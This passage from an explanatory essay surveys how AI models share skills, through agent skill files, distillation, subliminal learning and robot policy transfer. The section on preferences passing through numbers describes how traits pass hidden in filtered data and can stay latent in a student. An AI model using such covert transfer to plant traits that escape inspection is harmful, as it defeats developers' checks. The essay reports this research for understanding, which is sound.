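Most of the benefit disappeared once the agent had to find the files. Even when it had only the right files, it read all of them in just 49% of its attempts. Two other models, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5, did slightly worse in the last search than with no files, apparently because they followed unhelpful instructions.

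Liu and colleagues also object that the right files were unrealistically well suited to the tasks. One task asked for the days on which certain rivers flooded, and its three files explained how to download the water levels, where to find the flood thresholds and how to count the days. Li and colleagues had rejected files that contained answers or details of a particular task, but a file can follow that rule and still fit a task unusually well. The 16.6-point average gain is therefore better seen as how much good instructions can help when the right agent receives them than as how much agents gain in ordinary use.

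Agents can't easily avoid searching the library, because the descriptions of 34,000 skills would total about 3.4 million tokens. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey, cites one study in which performance fell sharply once an agent had more than about 64 to 128 skills to choose from. So a shared library can become less useful to each agent as people add to it, unless the search improves too.

General advice may help less than specialized procedures. More than 60,000 public software projects include a file that explains the project to coding agents. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) reports that agents followed these files well and tested and explored more thoroughly, but didn't solve significantly more problems.

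### Skill files that one model writes for another

To teach one another this way, machines also have to write the files. Li and colleagues had agents write their own skill files before starting work. All three agents they tested did 8 to 12 points worse than with no files. Some never opened the files they had written, some had too little effort left for the task after writing them, and some wrote confident instructions that were wrong.

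Testing the files makes a large difference. In *SkillRevise* (2026), GPT-5.5 succeeded on 36% of tasks without a file and 40% with one it had written in a single attempt. It succeeded on 62% when it could revise the file up to three times after seeing what had gone wrong. That last figure is somewhat inflated, because the agent got several attempts at the same task and the best version counted.

Once a file works, models from other companies can often use it. *CoEvoSkills* (2026) reports that files developed by Claude Opus 4.6 raised the success rates of six other models by about 35 to 44 points. But GPT-5.2 did better with files it had developed itself (69.8%) than with Claude's (65.0%).

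A weaker model can even help a stronger one. In *WikiSkill* (2026), files developed by a small Qwen model with 4 billion weights raised Gemini 3.5 Flash's score on a mathematics test from 33.0% to 67.5%. On a test of office work, the files lowered the small model's score from 30.2% to 28.5% but raised a larger Qwen model's from 42.1% to 52.9%. The files apparently contained useful procedures that the small model couldn't carry out reliably itself, while a copy of its weights would have reproduced its weaknesses too.

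The form of the instructions also matters. *Break It Down, Pass It On* (2026) tested eleven models and found that skills helped with new tasks when they covered one step of a job but did harm when they covered a whole job. Instructions in ordinary language transferred better than program code.

Written skills can combine experience from models that are built differently, which averaging weights can't do. *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents scored 73.1% with skills developed from several different models' work, and between 36.0% and 59.4% with skills developed from a single model's work. But the skills didn't transfer well between jobs. Instructions for handling PDF files that were refined through use in one profession lowered scores in another by 4.8 to 7.5 points, because one profession needed summaries for executives and the other needed data to analyse.

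## What gets through when one model teaches another

A skill file doesn't change a model's weights, so an agent has to find and read the file again for every task. Distillation trains a student model to imitate a teacher's outputs. It changes the student's weights and works even between models with different architectures.

*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gave the method its name. Rich Caruana and his collaborators had already trained one small model to imitate a large group of models. Hinton and his colleagues suspected that there had been little follow-up because researchers equated a network's knowledge with the values of its weights, which made it hard to see how a network of a different shape could have the same knowledge. They proposed thinking of knowledge as the way a network turns inputs into outputs. By that standard, the two-weight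 taxi networks have the same knowledge because they calculate the same fares.

### What a student learns from wrong answers

Suppose a network has to say what is in a photograph of a husky. It computes a score for each possible answer, say 5 for dog, 3 for wolf and 1 for cat, and turns the scores into probabilities with a formula called *softmax*:

probability of an answer = e^(its score ÷ T) ÷ the sum of e^(score ÷ T) over all the answers

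Here e is about 2.718, and T is a setting called the temperature. At the usual temperature of 1, the probabilities are 0.87 for dog, 0.12 for wolf and 0.02 for cat. At a temperature of 4, they are 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. (Rounding keeps each set from adding up to exactly 1.)

A student trained to match 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19 learns that this dog looks a lot like a wolf and less like a cat, which it couldn't learn from the label "dog" alone. This may help it with other huskies and with wolves. The probabilities at temperature 1 are in the same order, but those for the wrong answers are small and affect training less.

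The difference matters more when the teacher is very confident. Hinton and colleagues describe a network that gives one handwritten 2 a one-in-a-million chance of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion chance of being a 7. For another 2, the odds might be reversed. These probabilities show which 2s look like 3s and which look like 7s, but they are too small to influence a student. At a temperature of 20, the 3 gets about half as much probability as the right answer and the 7 gets about a third, so the student can learn from both.

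The student trains at the same high temperature as the teacher and returns to 1 afterwards. If the developers also know the correct answers, they can combine two losses:

loss = a × T² × (mismatch with the teacher at temperature T) + (1 − a) × (mismatch with the correct answer at temperature 1)

The program measures the mismatch as *cross-entropy*. It multiplies each answer's target probability by the negative logarithm of the student's probability for that answer, then adds up the results. For a given target, the total is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the target's. A high temperature T weakens the teacher's influence on the student's weights by a factor of about T², and multiplying the mismatch with the teacher by T² restores it. Otherwise, at a temperature of 4, the teacher would count for only about a sixteenth as much. Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results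 when the teacher counted for considerably more than the correct answers.

"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" reports a test on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the 10,000 test images. A smaller one made 146 errors when it was trained on the labels alone, and 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's probabilities. The large network had been trained on images shifted by a pixel or two. The small one was not, but it still gained some of the benefit by matching the large network's probabilities.

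The researchers then removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student misread 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test, mostly because one number, which sets how readily the network answers "3", was much too low. After the researchers raised that number, the student recognized 98.6% of the threes without having trained on any. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the probability of "3" that the teacher gave to images of other digits. But the researchers needed the test images to find the best correction, so the student could not have reached 98.6% by itself.

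Distillation can also combine several models. Hinton and colleagues trained ten speech-recognition networks from different initializations. Averaging their weights would probably have ruined them, but averaging their predictions is safe. One network correctly identified 58.9% of short slices of sound, and the ten together identified 61.1%. A single student trained on their average predictions reached 60.8%, keeping more than 80% of the improvement. All ten had learned from the same recordings, so this is weaker evidence that a student could combine what copies learned from doing different jobs.

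### Teaching with text

A language model chooses each token from tens of thousands of possibilities, or 50,304 in Pythia, a family of models built for research. Storing all the probabilities for one token of text takes about 800,000 bits at 16 bits each, while storing the token itself takes 16. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) mentions that several methods save space by keeping only the teacher's most likely tokens.

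Developers often can't get the teacher's probabilities, because many companies don't release them, and the probabilities of two models with different vocabularies don't correspond token for token. The student therefore usually trains on text written by the teacher. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, 2026) describes the usual procedure for teaching step-by-step reasoning. The teacher writes solutions to problems with known answers, the developers discard those that end in a wrong answer, and the student trains to predict each token of the remaining solutions.

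Text shows the student which word the teacher chose but not how probable the alternatives were. A teacher that gives "dog" a probability of 0.87 will write "dog" most of the time, so the student needs many examples to estimate the other probabilities.

A student trained only on its teacher's text may also make an early mistake in its own solution that the teacher never made, and nothing in its training shows how to continue from there. In *on-policy distillation*, the student writes the text and the teacher grades it. At every position, the teacher computes probabilities for the next token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards them. The teacher has to run throughout training, and the two models must share at least part of their vocabularies. When Tang and colleagues paired models from different families, they compared only the tokens that both vocabularies shared.

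### How closely students match their teachers

A student may improve without learning much from its teacher, because training on softened probabilities can also keep a network from becoming overconfident. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2026), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, trained 4,189 models to separate this effect from what the student learns from the teacher. In their main experiments, the student had the same architecture and initialization as the teacher, so its design did not prevent it from becoming an exact copy.

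The researchers compared each student with two controls. The first trained only on the correct answers, with the examples in a different order from the teacher's. The second trained as the student did, but with a "teacher" that always gave every answer the same probability. Knowledge counted as transferred only if the student's outputs were closer to the real teacher's than either control's were.

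These are the best results for one teacher in each test:

| Test | Control's disagreement with the teacher | Student's disagreement with the teacher | Control's accuracy | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures, ordinary teacher | 15.3% | 15.1% | 60.7% | 60.5% |
| Pictures, teacher trained on altered pictures | 19.5% | 13.6% | 65.7% | 64.4% |
| Spoken commands | 12.5% | 11.4% | 89.2% | 88.7% |
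| Shakespeare, predicting the next character | 24.2% | 18.2% | 57.8% | 58.3% |

The ordinary picture-classifying teacher got 99.98% of its training pictures right, so its probabilities added very little to the labels. Much more passed to the student when the teacher had trained on distorted pictures and its predictions were less confident. Even then, a control student whose teacher gave meaningless outputs was more accurate than any student with a real teacher. The control was also the most accurate on spoken commands. In these tests, at least, most of the gain in accuracy probably didn't come from the teacher's knowledge.

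A real teacher was more useful with text, and sometimes with pictures. On ImageNet, a much larger picture collection, a small student reached 70.3%, compared with 68.4% for the best control.

When a lot transferred from teacher to student, the student picked up the teacher's mistakes more readily than its correct answers. In the Shakespeare test, agreement with the teacher rose by up to 10 percentage points where the teacher was wrong, but by just over 2 points where it was right. Larger students picked up more of both, but the increase with size was much steeper for mistakes.

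Some of this imbalance comes from how the researchers measured it. Two independent models already agree on most of the questions that one of them gets right, so agreement there can't rise much. They rarely make the same mistake by chance, so agreement on errors has far more room to grow. The result still matters for anyone who uses one model to check another. If one AI doctor taught another, they might agree on a wrong diagnosis, and a hospital could mistake that for independent confirmation.

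The language models in these experiments were tiny, so the exact figures may not apply to large chatbots. The researchers ran most tests at a temperature of 1, and raising it, as Hinton and colleagues recommended, reduced the transfer further.

A student also can't learn from imitation what its teacher has missed. Hara and Hino (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification*, proved this for a simplified kind of network by comparing the student with both the teacher and the true rule. Suppose a teacher network predicts taxi fares but never learned that taxis charge 5 dollars extra at night. A student can match the teacher perfectly and still predict night fares that are 5 dollars too low. If the real surcharge rises to 10 dollars, the student's predictions will be 10 dollars too low, but its score for imitating the teacher will stay the same.

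Random mistakes are different, because a student can average them out over many examples. Hara and Hino cite earlier theoretical work in which students became more accurate than their imperfect teachers.

### When the student is much smaller

Several earlier studies found that a stronger teacher can produce a worse student if the student is far less capable than the teacher, a problem called the *capacity gap*. In 2025, separate teams led by Li and by Chen reported the same problem in step-by-step reasoning. It seemed that a small model might learn more from a weaker teacher whose solutions it could follow.

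Kajitsuka and colleagues repeated part of this work and added a missing comparison, the student's score before any teaching. Most of the students got worse at mathematics after being taught, so the earlier experiment had mainly compared how much harm different teachers did. It had also used only problems that both teachers solved, which removed one of the stronger teacher's advantages.

For a fairer test, Kajitsuka and colleagues chose 15 reasoning tasks on which the teachers were far ahead of the students, and used every correct solution each teacher produced. They looked for one sign of a capacity gap: the smallest students did better with the weaker teacher, and this advantage shrank or reversed in larger students. When the teachers had 14 billion and 72 billion weights, teaching reliably helped on 11 tasks, and this pattern appeared on 8 of them. When one teacher wrote short solutions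 and the other wrote long ones, the pattern appeared on 2 of 10 tasks.

The researchers conclude that the gap does not consistently dominate. That seems too mild for teachers of different sizes, since 8 out of 11 is a clear majority. But most of the results come from single runs on small tests, and no gap held up reliably when they repeated four of the tasks with different random seeds. On tasks where one teacher was much better than the other, the better teacher's students did at least as well as the other's. A further test suggested this was mainly because the better teacher solved more problems and so supplied more examples, rather than because it explained them better.

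Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, tested whether small models can follow a correct solution by showing them the first quarter, half or three quarters of it and having them write the rest. They used the same 1,000 solutions for models of three sizes. In a separate experiment, models learned from the next larger model in the same family by matching its probabilities.

| Student's weights | Partial solutions it completed correctly | Change in mathematics score after teaching | Change in programming score after teaching |
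|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 71.0% | +4.3 points | +3.7 points |
| 1.7 billion | 85.5% | +2.6 points | +2.4 points |
| 4 billion | 91.9% | 0.0 points | +1.8 points |
| 8 billion | Not tested | −1.0 points | +0.6 points |

The same correct solution can therefore be useful to one student model and nearly useless to another. On the solutions that gave the smallest model the most trouble, that model succeeded 48% of the time, while the 4-billion-weight model succeeded 85% of the time.

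The smallest students gained the most from teaching. This doesn't necessarily contradict the capacity gap, because their teachers were only two or three times their size, so the experiment provides little evidence about much larger differences. The programming gains are also small in absolute terms. The test has 164 problems, so a gain of 3.7 points means six more correct answers.

### Preferences that pass through numbers

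Student models can also pick up things that nobody meant to teach them. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported the best-known case in 2025 and called it *subliminal learning*. They instructed a model to prefer owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and filtered the output so that none of it mentioned owls. They then trained another copy of the original model on the numbers. After this training, the student was more likely to name the owl when asked for its favourite animal.

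*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) notes that the preference did not pass between models with different origins, such as from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

A network with only one weight shows why a shared origin could matter. The weight is 2, and it sets both the network's score for writing the number 7 and its score for naming the owl. Training the network to name owls more often raises the weight to 3, so its score for 7 also rises to 3. A copy of the original network is then trained only to match the new score for 7. Its weight also rises from 2 to 3, which raises its owl score even though none of its training data concerned owls. A network with a separate weight for each score could match the new score for 7 by changing one weight, and its owl score would stay at 2.

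Cloud and colleagues proved more generally that if the teacher and student start from the same weights, a small enough step of imitation on any data can't move the student away from what the teacher was trained to do. The proof doesn't guarantee that the student will change noticeably.

Skills can pass this way too. Dubiński and colleagues trained a model to count how often a letter occurs in a list of words, which raised its accuracy from 27.3% to 95.2%. They then had it answer unrelated requests and removed anything that mentioned counting letters or spelling, which left 11,000 answers. When they trained a student from the same original model on these answers, its accuracy at counting letters rose to 59.8%. In an earlier version of the experiment, the student's accuracy rose to 44.1%, while that of a control student trained on the untaught model's answers stayed at 26.6%.

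They also tried a skill the student didn't already have, predicting the outputs of a small network with random weights. The teacher's predictions accounted for 92% of the variation in those outputs, the student's for 38%, and a straight-line formula's for 27%. The student needed the teacher's probabilities to learn this. When it trained only on the text, it learned to answer with four numbers but not which numbers to give.

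It is striking that a skill can pass between models this way, but this is a poor method for sharing one deliberately. Models with the same origin usually have the same architecture, so an owner who wants to share the whole skill can copy the weights. The findings matter more to developers who train models on text from other models and assume they can tell what the text contains by reading it.

The student also does not always pick up exactly what the teacher had. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) taught models preferences for particular colours, animals and cities, with 30 options in each group. A teacher that preferred emerald, for instance, could increase a student's preference for green more than for emerald. In 678 of 900 cases, some other option gained more than the teacher's own. The teacher's option came first in the other 222, compared with the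 30 expected if the gains had been random.

Researchers are also unsure what such a student has learned. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that the usual experiments use a teacher that favours something, such as owls, so the results can't show whether the student now shares that preference or the idea of an owl has merely become more prominent in it.

### Transfer between models with different origins

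Tang and colleagues tested whether a shared origin is necessary. They used small research models with public training histories and varied what the teacher and student had in common. As in Cloud's experiment, the student trained on filtered sequences of numbers. They then measured the probability that the student would name the teacher's preferred animal, and subtracted the same probability for a matched control trained on numbers from a model without the preference.

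They did this thousands of times with different training settings, many of which produced little or no effect. To find out whether anything passed, they counted the students that gave the animal a higher probability than every control did. For example, if the controls gave it 1%, 2% and 4%, a student had to give it more than 4% to count.

| What the teacher and student have in common | Students that beat every control | Median rise among those students |
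|---|---|---|
| Everything (the same Pythia model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Initialization, but not the order of the training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of the training data, but not initialization | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither initialization nor the order of the data | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia design, but not size | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Not even architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

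The medians include only students that beat all the controls. This hardly matters when teacher and student were the same model, because nearly all of those students did. Between Pythia and OLMo, the 2.5-point median covers only the most successful 14%, so the rise in a typical run was probably smaller.

The effect between different architectures is real, though. The researchers repeatedly shuffled which results belonged to students and which to controls, to see how many successes chance would produce. In 95% of the shuffles there were at most 229 successes, compared with 774 in the actual results. A shared origin is therefore not strictly necessary, but it makes a very large difference. Some of the strongest results between different Pythia models came after the students had trained for so long that they had become worse at ordinary language.

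*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between larger OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. For instance, the Qwen student chose tigers 8.4% of the time before training on numbers from an OLMo model that preferred tigers, and 2.6% afterward. The experiment covered three animals, not thousands of combinations of settings, so it could easily have missed an effect as weak and irregular as the one Tang and colleagues found.

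Preferences passed more consistently when the student wrote ordinary text and the teacher graded it. Tang and colleagues removed any text that mentioned the chosen animal, the bear, but the preference still passed in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. The teacher's probabilities can explain much of this. They covered every token, including "bear", so the student could learn that the teacher gave that word a higher probability than usual. In a related test, the researchers left 43 animal names out of the comparison, and almost nothing passed from a smaller Pythia model to a larger one.

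### Ten students in a row

If each student becomes the next one's teacher, small losses could add up. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, tested this with a Qwen model with 7 billion weights. They first trained a copy to name the owl when asked to choose an animal. That copy then wrote 30,000 sequences of numbers, and the researchers kept only those containing nothing but digits and punctuation. A fresh copy of the original model trained on these and wrote the numbers for the next student, and so on for ten generations.

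The first teacher named the owl every time. Across three such chains, the first students named it in 55.6% of their answers and the tenth students in 21.1%. The original model never named it in 300 answers. Most of the loss came at the first step, where the training material changed from text about owls to numbers. The preference then faded slowly, and ten generations are too few to show whether it would eventually disappear.

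The researchers had picked two of the three teachers because most of their output passed the filter, so a typical chain might pass on the preference less well. Eight teachers trained in the same way all named the owl every time, but the share of their output that passed the filter ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%. A fourth chain didn't pass on the preference because its teacher wrote mostly words instead of numbers, and too little of its output passed the filter. All the models had the same origin, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen in a chain of models with different origins.

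A student could also have a preference without showing it. The tenth students had trained with Qwen's standard opening instruction in their context. Without it, they never named the owl, but their internal states were still shifted in the same direction as the first teacher's. Adding a similar shift to the original model's states made it name the owl in about 19% of its answers, even without the instruction. A developer who tested such a student in only one setting could wrongly conclude that it had inherited nothing.

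Copying files avoids this kind of loss. If someone copied the first teacher's weights ten times in a row, the tenth copy would name the owl as often as the original.

### The price of teaching instead of copying

Teaching a model also takes much longer than sending it the text. Suppose a model with a trillion weights writes 10 billion tokens to teach a model with 4 billion weights. The text is about 180 billion bits, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection can send in three minutes. Generating it takes about two operations per weight per token, or 2 × 10²² in total. A thousand chips like those in the earlier training example would need about 14 hours, and probably longer, because chips usually work less efficiently when they generate text. Training the smaller model on the text would take another ten minutes.

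The owner has to do this only once for each student design. The finished student would be an 8-gigabyte file, which the same connection could send to another machine in about a minute. A robot maker could therefore have a large model teach a single small model, then copy the result to its whole fleet. Another maker with a different small model could use the same text but would have to train its own student.

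Different models can therefore share a good deal through teaching, but not everything one learns becomes something "all the others know", as Hinton put it. Developers would also have to test each student model on the job it will do, because a student that imitates its teacher well may still have the teacher's blind spots, and reading the training text won't reveal everything else it has picked up.

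## Whether practical skills can be learned by machines and copied

One machine has to learn a skill before a robot maker can copy it to the whole fleet. If Polanyi was right, a description won't be enough and the machine will need examples or practice. The copied weights may still be of little use to a robot with longer arms, or in a kitchen with unfamiliar cupboards.

### What an assistant learned from good customer-service agents

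The best-known evidence that a machine can learn an unwritten skill at work comes from customer service. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 agents, mostly in the Philippines, who answered technical questions by text chat for a large business software company.

Customer support is hard to reduce to rules. A good agent asks more questions before offering a solution, to avoid wasting time on the wrong problem, and can tell when a customer needs reassurance. A separate company built an assistant by fine-tuning a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 on past chats. Each chat had labels for its outcome, such as whether the agent solved the problem and how long it took, and chats by the best agents counted for more. The company also trained the model to prefer sympathetic replies and suitable technical documents, but nobody had to spell out everything the best agents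 did differently. During a chat, the assistant suggested replies that the agent could use, change or ignore.

Agents got the assistant at different times, mostly in the autumn of 2020 and the following winter, so the researchers could compare the change in each agent's output with the change over the same months among agents who didn't have it yet. If an agent went from solving 2.0 problems an hour to 2.6 after getting the assistant, while agents without it improved by 0.2, the assistant's estimated effect would be 0.4 problems an hour.

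Agents with the assistant solved an average of 0.30 more problems an hour, a gain of 15%. Less skilled and less experienced agents gained about 30%, while the output of the best agents hardly changed. Agents with the assistant and two months' experience did as well as agents with more than six months' experience and no assistant.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the assistant spread the habits of the best agents to the others. Weaker agents began to write more like stronger ones. During occasional outages, agents still solved more problems an hour than before they first used the assistant, especially if they had followed its suggestions closely. If it had only saved them typing, that gain should have disappeared.

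The outages don't show what kind of knowledge the agents had learned, though. The assistant also linked to the company's internal documents, and agents could still remember documents they had already read when it went down, so some of the gain may come from ordinary written facts. Most of the gain was also in speed, with agents finishing each chat sooner and handling more chats at once. The share of problems they solved rose by only 1.3 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

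Managers chose who got the assistant first and might have favoured agents who were already improving. To check this, the researchers used the date when each agent's team first got access, which a manager's opinion of one agent was less likely to affect. The estimated gain rose to 0.55 problems an hour. A small randomized pilot gave results similar to the main ones, but the researchers had no records for its control group, so they compared the pilot's agents with all other agents without the assistant.

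In a field experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, *Generative AI in Action* (2026) found that AI help can improve how customer service agents deal with customers without improving how well they solve the customers' problems. The help also disrupted the work of the best agents. An AI assistant may learn a good agent's manner more easily than the agent's ability to diagnose a fault.

Text chat is also an unusually easy case. Nobody had written down how to be a good agent, but the agents typed everything they told customers, so the company already had a record of the skill in use. There is no such record of a surgeon's hand movements unless someone films them or attaches sensors to the surgeon's hands.

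The assistant also made no suggestions on topics with too few past chats, so it depends on people to solve new problems first. Brynjolfsson and colleagues worry that later versions of the assistant will have less to learn from if the best agents stop working out their own answers. Those agents followed its suggestions more and more, even though the quality of their chats fell slightly.

### Advice for people who work with their hands

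A language model's advice may help less when the work is physical. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either language models and the internet or the internet alone. In the group with language models, 5.2% completed the core sequence of laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

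That is four people out of 77 against five out of 76, so the difference could easily be chance. But so few people finished that the trial can't rule out that the models cut the success rate to about a quarter of what it would have been without them, or raised it about two and a half times. The participants also used models from mid-2025, which newer models have since surpassed.

Both studies measured what a machine passed on to people, and a person who gets good advice still has to practise. A better test of Polanyi's argument is whether a robot can learn a physical skill itself.

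### Teaching a robot to fold a shirt

Robots now learn many household skills by imitation. An operator steers a robot's arms by remote control while the robot records its camera images and joint movements. Researchers then train a neural network to predict the next movements from the images, much as a language model predicts the next piece of text. They call the trained network a *policy*.

*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy that the robotics company Physical Intelligence built largely in this way. The policy uses the same set of about 5 billion weights to make espresso, fold laundry, fold boxes and peel vegetables. In the company's own tests, its success rate on tasks it had trained on was often above 90%.

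The researchers faced a version of Polanyi's problem. A written label can leave out details that decide whether a task succeeds. The look of a cleanly folded T-shirt, they note, may be hard to put into words. They therefore also trained the policy on pictures of how the scene should look a few moments later. The policy can learn from such a picture even if nobody can describe what makes the fold good.

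Verbal instructions became more useful once robots had basic skills. Physical Intelligence's announcement *π0.7* (2026) describes asking a robot to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task nobody had deliberately taught it. The robot made several false starts and didn't finish. It did much better when a person talked it through the job in steps, such as opening the air fryer. The researchers then trained a planning model on these instructions, and the robot could do the job alone about as well as it had with the person's help. It had already learned how to grip and lift in earlier training, so the instructions could help by specifying what to do next.

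This is good evidence that a machine can learn physical skills nobody has written down, although people spent a lot of time demonstrating them. Copying the finished policy to another robot of the same design would take a minute or two on a fast home connection, and that robot should then fold shirts about as well as the first.

### Why another arm needs different movements

A robot with a different body can't just repeat the same movements. Imagine an arm that moves flat across a table. The shoulder turns the whole arm by an angle a, and the elbow bends the forearm by a further angle b. If the upper arm has length U and the forearm has length F, the hand ends up here:

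distance forward = U × cos(a) + F × cos(a + b)

distance to the left = U × sin(a) + F × sin(a + b)

Suppose a robot's upper arm and forearm are each 40 centimetres long. With its shoulder at 0 degrees and its elbow at 90, its hand reaches a cup 40 centimetres forward and 40 to the left. A second robot has a 50-centimetre upper arm and a 30-centimetre forearm. At the same angles, its hand is 50 centimetres forward and 30 to the left, so it misses the cup by 14 centimetres. To reach the cup, it needs a shoulder angle of about 13 degrees and an elbow angle of about 94.

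A program can calculate these angles if it knows the lengths. Engineers can therefore have a policy choose where the hand should go and leave the joints to a separate program on each robot. This doesn't work when the place is out of reach, such as when a robot with a 70-centimetre arm has to touch a cup 75 centimetres away. The approach may also not help much in practice. Ai and colleagues found that controlling the hand's position instead of the joints didn't noticeably improve transfer with their earlier policies.

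Other differences between robots also matter. If the camera is a few centimetres to one side, the cup appears in a different part of the picture. A rubber fingertip can hold a glass that would slip from a metal one, and a heavy arm takes longer to stop. Robots may also take commands at different rates. Physical Intelligence's large industrial arms run at 20 commands a second and its other robots at 50, so a sequence of 50 commands would last 2.5 seconds on the large arms and one second on the others.

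Even two robots of the same model differ slightly, and wear increases the difference. If the shoulder joint of an 80-centimetre arm is off by one degree, the hand is off by 1.4 centimetres. The analog taxi meters similarly gave different fares at the same dial setting. But a robot can watch its hand through a camera and keep correcting its aim, so a small joint error doesn't necessarily spoil the skill. A worn gripper that lets things slip is harder to correct for, because the robot may need a different grip.

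### One demonstration for three robots

One solution is to describe a skill without referring to any robot's joints. EPFL's *How to teach the same skill to different robots* (2026) reports on Kinematic Intelligence, a system that researchers at the Swiss university published in Science Robotics. They recorded a person's movements with motion capture and turned them into a general movement strategy. They also classified robot designs by how far the joints can move and which positions the robot must avoid to stay stable. The system uses this classification to fit the strategy to each robot.

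In one test, a person pushed a wooden block off a conveyor belt onto a workbench, placed it on a table and threw it into a basket. Three different commercial robots then reproduced the sequence, each doing different steps. They still succeeded when the researchers changed which robot did which step.

The experiment shows that a skill can be transferred between robots with different bodies without anyone reprogramming it for each one. But the university's account gives no success rates, and the system must be given each robot's physical limits in advance. The tasks also suit the method, because pushing, placing and throwing a block depend mostly on how the hand moves. A robot folding a shirt must also detect how the cloth has fallen and adjust to it.

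### Robots the policy has never controlled

Another approach is to train one policy on data from many kinds of robot. In 2023, 34 laboratories began pooling their data in a project called Open X-Embodiment, and collected nearly a million attempts at tasks by 22 types of robot. *The Global Project to Make a General Robotic Brain*, an article by members of the project in IEEE Spectrum, reports that at five of the laboratories, a policy trained on these data succeeded on average about 50% more often than each laboratory's own best system. An improvement of 50% would mean, for example, 60 successes in 100 attempts instead of 40. The policy used the camera picture to identify which robot it was controlling.

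The pooled data helped even Google's robot, which had supplied more than 100,000 demonstrations of its own. Adding the other robots' data made it about three times as good at following unfamiliar instructions, such as moving an apple between a can and an orange. Different kinds of robot can therefore learn from one another's experience. But these tests used kinds of robot that were already in the training data, and controlling a new kind is harder.

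Zha, Hancock and colleagues (2026) note in *LAP* that even changing the gripper or the camera position often makes a robot's policy fail. They trained their policy to describe each movement in ordinary words, such as "move left 5 cm", while a smaller network learned to produce the actual motion. Such a phrase means the same thing for any arm, and the language model inside the policy can already interpret it to some extent.

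*Supply Geometry, Learn Execution* (2026) goes further by giving the policy the positions of objects relative to the hand but no information about the robot's joints. Ai and colleagues, by contrast, relied on varied data. They had their policy fold shirts with a pair of large industrial arms, the UR5e, although none of the folding demonstrations came from that pair and most came from smaller, lighter robots.

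| Policy | New robot and task | Success on the new robot | Results in more familiar conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zha and colleagues | Three real arms, simple tasks such as moving objects | Over 50% | On a familiar arm, level with a policy fine-tuned for that arm |
| Ai and colleagues | Pair of UR5e arms, folding shirts | 80% | Often over 90% on tasks in the training data |
| *Supply Geometry, Learn Execution* | Five simulated arms | 80.2% | 98.5% on a standard simulated test |

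Each method either did far better than earlier ones under its own conditions or matched a strong human standard. The other publicly available policies that Zha and colleagues tried never succeeded on the new arms. In the simulated test, earlier methods reached at most 33.0%. These figures can't be used to rank the methods against each other, because the tasks differed and one test was simulated.

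The new arms in Zha's test may have been more familiar than they seem. *Cloak* (2026) points out that their grippers all had two parallel jaws of the same colour, so they looked much the same to the camera. *Cloak* deals with this by hiding the gripper from the part of the policy that processes images. Harder tasks also needed further training. After 20 demonstrations on one of the new robots, Zha's policy got about halfway, on average, through hanging a roll of tape on a rack.

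The shirt-folding result is the most impressive of these because it involved a difficult task on real robots. Ai and colleagues also asked ten of their most experienced operators to fold shirts with the pair of large UR5e arms. The operators had practiced steering robots for an average of 375 hours but had never tried this task on these arms. They succeeded 80.6% of the time, almost exactly as often as the policy.

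The policy also changed its technique. Operators of the small robots often tilted the gripper to press the cloth against the table before lifting it. With the large arms, the policy reached straight down, which suited their shape better. When bagging items, it could use one long arm for what the smaller robot did with two. So it must have learned something about the task beyond a particular set of movements.

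But Physical Intelligence had included the large arms in the policy's training data for other tasks, though only rarely, so the policy had to combine a task and a robot it had already seen separately. The researchers also admit that their dataset is too large and varied for them to be certain which skills are new. Across all the tests of unfamiliar tasks, or familiar tasks on unfamiliar robots, the policy typically succeeded 60% to 80% of the time. That may be acceptable for laundry, where someone can refold a shirt, but it is far too low for stitching a blood vessel.

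A robot can also learn something just by watching. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) describes a robot policy that predicts both future video and movements. The researchers gave it 10 to 20 minutes of video of a different two-armed robot, without any record of how that robot's joints had moved. Its average progress on tasks it hadn't trained on rose from 38.3% to 55.4%. Using video of people instead raised it to 54.3%, with a standard error of about 10 points, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. If the result holds up, a machine could acquire part of a person's manual skill without a description of the skill or a person steering a robot.

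### What robot fleets have shown

Robots in a fleet can share their experience as well as their trained weights. *How Robots Can Acquire New Skills from Their Shared Experience* (Levine, Lillicrap and Kalakrishnan, 2016) describes a small demonstration at Google in which several robots with copies of the same network practised opening a door. Each robot added random variations to its movements and sent a record of its attempts to a central server. The server used all the records to improve the network, and the robots regularly fetched the new version. They learned to open the door in a few hours.

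In another experiment, each robot had a different door, and a person first guided its arm through the movement. After a couple of hours of shared practice, the network could open a door with a handle that none of the robots had encountered. Levine and colleagues write that robots can "instantaneously transmit their experience", but turning that experience into a skill still took hours. They report that sharing made learning faster but give no figures for a robot practising alone.

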